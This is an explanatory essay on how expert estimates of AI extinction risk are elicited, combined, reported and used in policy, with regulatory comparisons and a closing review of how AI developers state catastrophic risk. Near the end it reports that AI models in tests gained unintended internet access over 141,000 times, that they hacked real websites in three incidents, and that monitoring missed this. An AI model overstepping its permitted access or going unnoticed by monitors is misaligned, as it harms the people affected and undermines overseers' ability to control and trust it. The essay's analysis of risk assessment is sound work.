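A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else says. If one expert answers 0% and another 100%, the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer at all. If the lowest of the five experts had answered zero instead of 0.0001%, the organiser's way of handling it would largely determine the result:

| Treatment of the zero | Geometric mean of odds |
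|---|---|
| Keep it | 0% |
| Replace it with 1 in a quadrillion | 0.006% |
| Replace it with 1 in a billion | 0.10% |
| Replace it with 1 in a million | 0.41% |
| Leave that expert out | 3.2% |

The mean would still be 12.2% and the median 1%. If the expert does not explain what she meant by zero, an organiser who uses the geometric mean should publish it for several replacement values.

### Which rule to use

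The median is the natural choice for describing what a typical panel member thinks. It is also least affected by careless answers, which are hard to rule out in a large survey where people spend a minute or two on each question.

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has a different problem, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. If it gives each of the five experts a one-in-five chance of being right, it has to use the mean, 12.2%, to be consistent. But it should first ask whether it believes the expert who said 50% is as likely to be right as the others, because the mean falls to 2.8% without that estimate.

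The case for the geometric mean is strongest when experts have thought carefully about very small numbers, nobody answers zero, and the organiser can test the rule on similar questions that have resolved. For AI extinction, the organiser can't run that test, and the tiny answers that affect the geometric mean most are also the hardest to check. The organiser can apply weights based on seed questions to either the geometric or the arithmetic mean, but the weights don't remove these problems.

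The organiser should choose how to combine the answers before they arrive. In the five-expert example, the choice between the mean and the geometric mean changes the result by a factor of 30.

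## Reporting the estimate and deciding what it can be used for

A panel's final figure can depend on the form of the question and the rule for combining the answers, and readers can't tell how much from the figure alone. The organiser should therefore publish enough for an outsider to recalculate the figure and see how much a different question form or combining rule could have changed it.

### What to publish

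1. The exact question, with the definition of the outcome, the date, and anything respondents had to assume.
2. The form of the answer, including any examples people saw and any limit on what they could enter.
3. How many people the organiser invited, how many answered this particular question, and how many refused or dropped out, with anything the organiser learned about them.
4. Every answer, without names and including the zeros. If that would identify people, the number of answers within each factor of ten will do.
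5. The rule for combining the answers, when the organiser chose it, and the result under at least one other rule.
6. The results of any other wording or format, even from a small trial.
7. Respondents' written reasons, or a summary that includes the minority's.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the XPT's figures as a guide to policy in an essay in AI as Normal Technology, but they praise the tournament's transparency. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only combined numbers.

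### A news report of the 5% figure

IT Brew, a news site for information technology workers, reported with some relief that experts in the 2023 ESPAI gave only an "average estimate of 5%" for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction.

| Item | In the article | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Extinction caused by future AI advances | "Or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; no time limit |
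| Form of answer | A percentage | Nobody had tested whether these researchers would answer differently in odds |
| People | 2,778 researchers published at six top venues | Only 15% of those contacted took part, and 1,321 answered this question |
| Spread | None | 47% answered 10% or more |
| Combining rule | "Average" | The 5% is a median, and the mean was 16.2% |
| Other wordings | None | The median was 10% when the question named a loss of control |
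| Reasons | None | Respondents did not have to give any |

The errors do not all point the same way. Leaving out disempowerment makes extinction look more likely than the answers imply, while calling the median an average hides a mean three times as high. A more accurate version is not much longer:

AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but almost half of the 1,321 who replied said 10% or more. A slightly different question produced a median of 10%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey.

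### The argument against using the figures in policy

An estimate may be an unsuitable basis for policy even when it is fully reported. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no way to persuade a sceptic of their estimates of extinction risk from AI, because there is no suitable reference class, no adequate theory and no way to measure skill at forecasting such unlikely events.

They also object on political grounds, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it would owe an explanation to the people who lost out, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% would not provide one. They don't object to companies or academics using the same forecasts.

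They also suspect that the figures are too high, partly because of who chooses to become an AI researcher, and partly because a high estimate has become a way of showing commitment in the AI safety community. Less convincingly, they argue that an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range because the logarithmic score penalizes her so heavily for ruling out something that happens. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Her best answer under any proper scoring rule is the average, about 5%. That is near the high end, but it isn't an exaggeration, because those are also the odds at which she should be willing to bet.

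### Replies

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answers that policymakers have no alternative to guessing. A government that speeds up a technology is betting that its harms will be small compared with its benefits, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. The reader agreed with their recommendation that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thought policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

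This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a government can avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't show that the government should take its judgement from a survey. Grace herself thinks the best response to the survey's figures is often more careful analysis, done urgently.

Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to using the figures to show that some AI researchers are worried, but they doubt that this needs numbers, since the Center for AI Safety showed it in 2023 with a short public statement. However, the ESPAI can also show how common the worry is, within the limits of its sample, whereas the statement could not because people chose whether to sign it.

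Rough figures may also be good enough to rank risks. The XPT's superforecasters put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. If they overstated both by the same factor, AI would still rank higher. But the ranking could be wrong if people exaggerate an unfamiliar danger more than a familiar one, as they may. Comparing an elicited figure for AI with a calculated one for asteroids is riskier still, because the two contain different kinds of error.

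A second reader of the essay raised a problem that these replies don't address. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single probability doesn't show that. If astronomers were sure to find and deflect every large asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would still be a mistake. AI forecasts also depend on the precautions each forecaster expects. An organiser can help by asking for two probabilities, one if a government adopts a specific policy and one if it does not.

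### When to use elicitation at all

Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades eliciting judgements about climate change and pollution, set out limits on the method in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). Morgan thinks elicitation should supplement research and never be a cheap replacement for it. An organiser should use it only if the best available research will still leave too much unknown when the decision is due. The experts must also be able to predict, because someone can explain past events very well without being able to forecast new ones. When experts hold very different views of how the world works, Morgan prefers to work out the consequences of each view separately rather than average the views.

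AI catastrophe meets the first condition, at least for decisions governments must make in the next few years, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second. The warning about averaging applies to the sceptics and worried participants in the adversarial collaboration, whose combined median of 2.2% described almost nobody's opinion.

In a 2020 article in the journal *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers have used to quantify existential risks. They judged each method on how rigorous it is, how well it handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to researchers with few resources, and how useful it is for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but found that people who study existential risk often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

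Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in the same journal that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. By that standard, a survey question that takes a minute to answer should carry less weight than a detailed risk model. Baum also wrote that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of a catastrophe, and that analysts should start from the decision.

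### How much precision a decision needs

Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk. If p is the probability of extinction and L is the loss it would cause, the measure is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

so the break-even probability is C / (r × L). The two measures below are invented. The loss is eight billion lives at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion, which is a low value per life by the standards of American regulators and leaves out future generations.

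| | Testing programme | Pause in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $12 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.1% | 10% |
| Benefit if the risk is 5% | $400 billion | $40 trillion |
| Benefit if the risk is 0.5% | $40 billion | $4 trillion |
| Break-even probability | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | 1.5% |

The testing programme is worth paying for at either 5% or 0.5%, so a government can decide to fund it without settling which figure is right. The pause is worth its cost at 5% but far too expensive at 0.5%.

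A much lower estimate would change the first decision too. When members of the public answered in odds, their median estimate for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million. At that probability, the testing programme's benefit would be only about $270,000. The dispute over answer formats therefore matters even for decisions about cheap precautions, while the difference between a median of 3% and one of 5% will rarely matter.

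The case for the pause depends as much on how far it would reduce the risk as on the probability of catastrophe. If the pause removed 30% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability would fall to 0.5%, and if it removed only 3%, it would rise to 5%. A government with only a survey figure for p and a guess for r cannot settle the question by improving the estimate of p alone. The pause could even increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, in which case no probability would justify it.

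They also warn about the size of L. Some people count every human who might ever live, which makes the loss so large that the break-even probability falls almost to zero for any ordinary cost. Eliciting p more carefully would then make no difference.

If the organiser knows which decision the estimate will inform, they can calculate the break-even probability and ask experts whether the risk is above or below it. This is easier to answer than an open question, but the threshold could anchor experts' estimates, so the open question should come first.

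### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A range is the simplest alternative to a single number. Half of the XPT's AI experts gave between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by 2100, which an organiser could report as "roughly 1 in 400 to 1 in 8". This shows readers that the experts disagree by more than a factor of ten and avoids the false precision of a figure such as 2.13%. The organiser must make clear that the range describes differences between experts, because readers can easily confuse it with one expert's own uncertainty.

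An imprecise probability is a range that describes one person's belief. In terms of de Finetti's bets, she would buy a £1 ticket on the catastrophe at one price and sell it only at a higher one. If she would pay up to 0.1 pence and sell for no less than 10 pence, her probability runs from 0.1% to 10%, and she declines to bet at any price in between. She would approve the testing programme, because it is worth its cost across her whole range. She would have no settled view of the pause, because its break-even point of 1.5% lies inside the range. She may need a further rule to decide such cases, for example guarding against the worst outcome, and people will disagree about which rule to use.

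In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The known star supports a 1/6 "belief" that a star will come up. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because only the two blank sides are ruled out. The gap comes from the three unseen sides. If forced to give one probability, the person might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars.

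An expert on AI would similarly divide 100% into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. Lohn converts these into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both have a probability of 25% even though one thinks the question is well understood (C = 25%, N = 75%) and the other thinks almost nothing is known about it (C = 0.1%, N = 0.3%, leaving 99.6% for ignorance).

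Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, in which the worried group's initial median was 250 times the sceptics'. Both groups could have had the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe if the sceptics thought there was strong evidence against it and the worried group thought there was hardly any evidence either way. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups how strong they thought the evidence was.

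The method's results depend heavily on how ignorance is converted into a probability. If the expert who is 99.6% ignorant divided her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, her probability would be about 50% instead of 25%. Combined estimates are even more sensitive to assumptions. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and their evidence is independent. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities.

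His practical advice doesn't depend on the formulas. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators set maximum probabilities. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. For large airliners, American and European rules require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as about one such failure per billion flight hours or fewer.

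To set the one-in-a-billion limit, aviation regulators started from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours.

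LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid. That is about 0.2% a year, some 20 times the American benchmark for reactor core damage, which need not kill anyone. Nobody would license a reactor with such a figure, but nuclear engineers calculate theirs from the failure records of pumps, valves and operators, while LEAP's experts gave their own judgement.

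The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of reactor accidents in 1975. In 1978 independent reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary the following year. The reviewers still thought the method was good for finding a reactor's weak points, and regulators went on to rely on it. AI risk models could develop in the same way, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the probability of a catastrophe would be unenforceable today, because a developer could meet it by choosing optimistic experts.

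### How AI developers state the risk

Anthropic publishes regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own models and states its conclusions in words. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", and another rated the risk "very low, but higher than" it was for earlier models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

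Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month defines risk as expected harm. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks risk into the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would then do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. But it estimates these terms in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is widespread and undetected "very unlikely", and the resulting harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

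Readers can interpret those words very differently. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards would fail is 0.25%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, or 18 times as high. In a test that Morgan described, members of a scientific advisory board to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave minimum probabilities for "likely" that differed by a factor of 10,000. Aviation regulators avoid this by defining each term numerically. "Extremely remote", for instance, means between one in ten million and one in a billion per flight hour.

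Readers also can't tell from the wording alone what changed in Anthropic's assessment when it changed its risk rating. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays the company's explanation that its claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. In Lohn's terms, its ignorance rose and its certainty of no catastrophe fell, while the evidence for a catastrophe may not have changed much.

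METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

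Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement depends on the models' limited abilities, so it may not hold for stronger models.

thezvi gives a concrete reason to doubt the monitoring. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. Evidence that monitors found nothing is worth little if they can miss this much.

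METR's reviews of a separate risk, that AI will dangerously speed up research and development, show the same gap between a rating and the case for it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

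Two organisations that both call a risk "low" may not see the same risk, since one could mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants developers and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Numbers alone would not make that possible, because a developer could choose a percentage as freely as it now chooses a word. But if the developer stated a range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year", a reviewer who agreed with the rating could at least check whether they also agreed about the risk.

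The law does not necessarily require even a range. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them use a word such as "moderate" instead of a percentage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks but sets no maximum probability.
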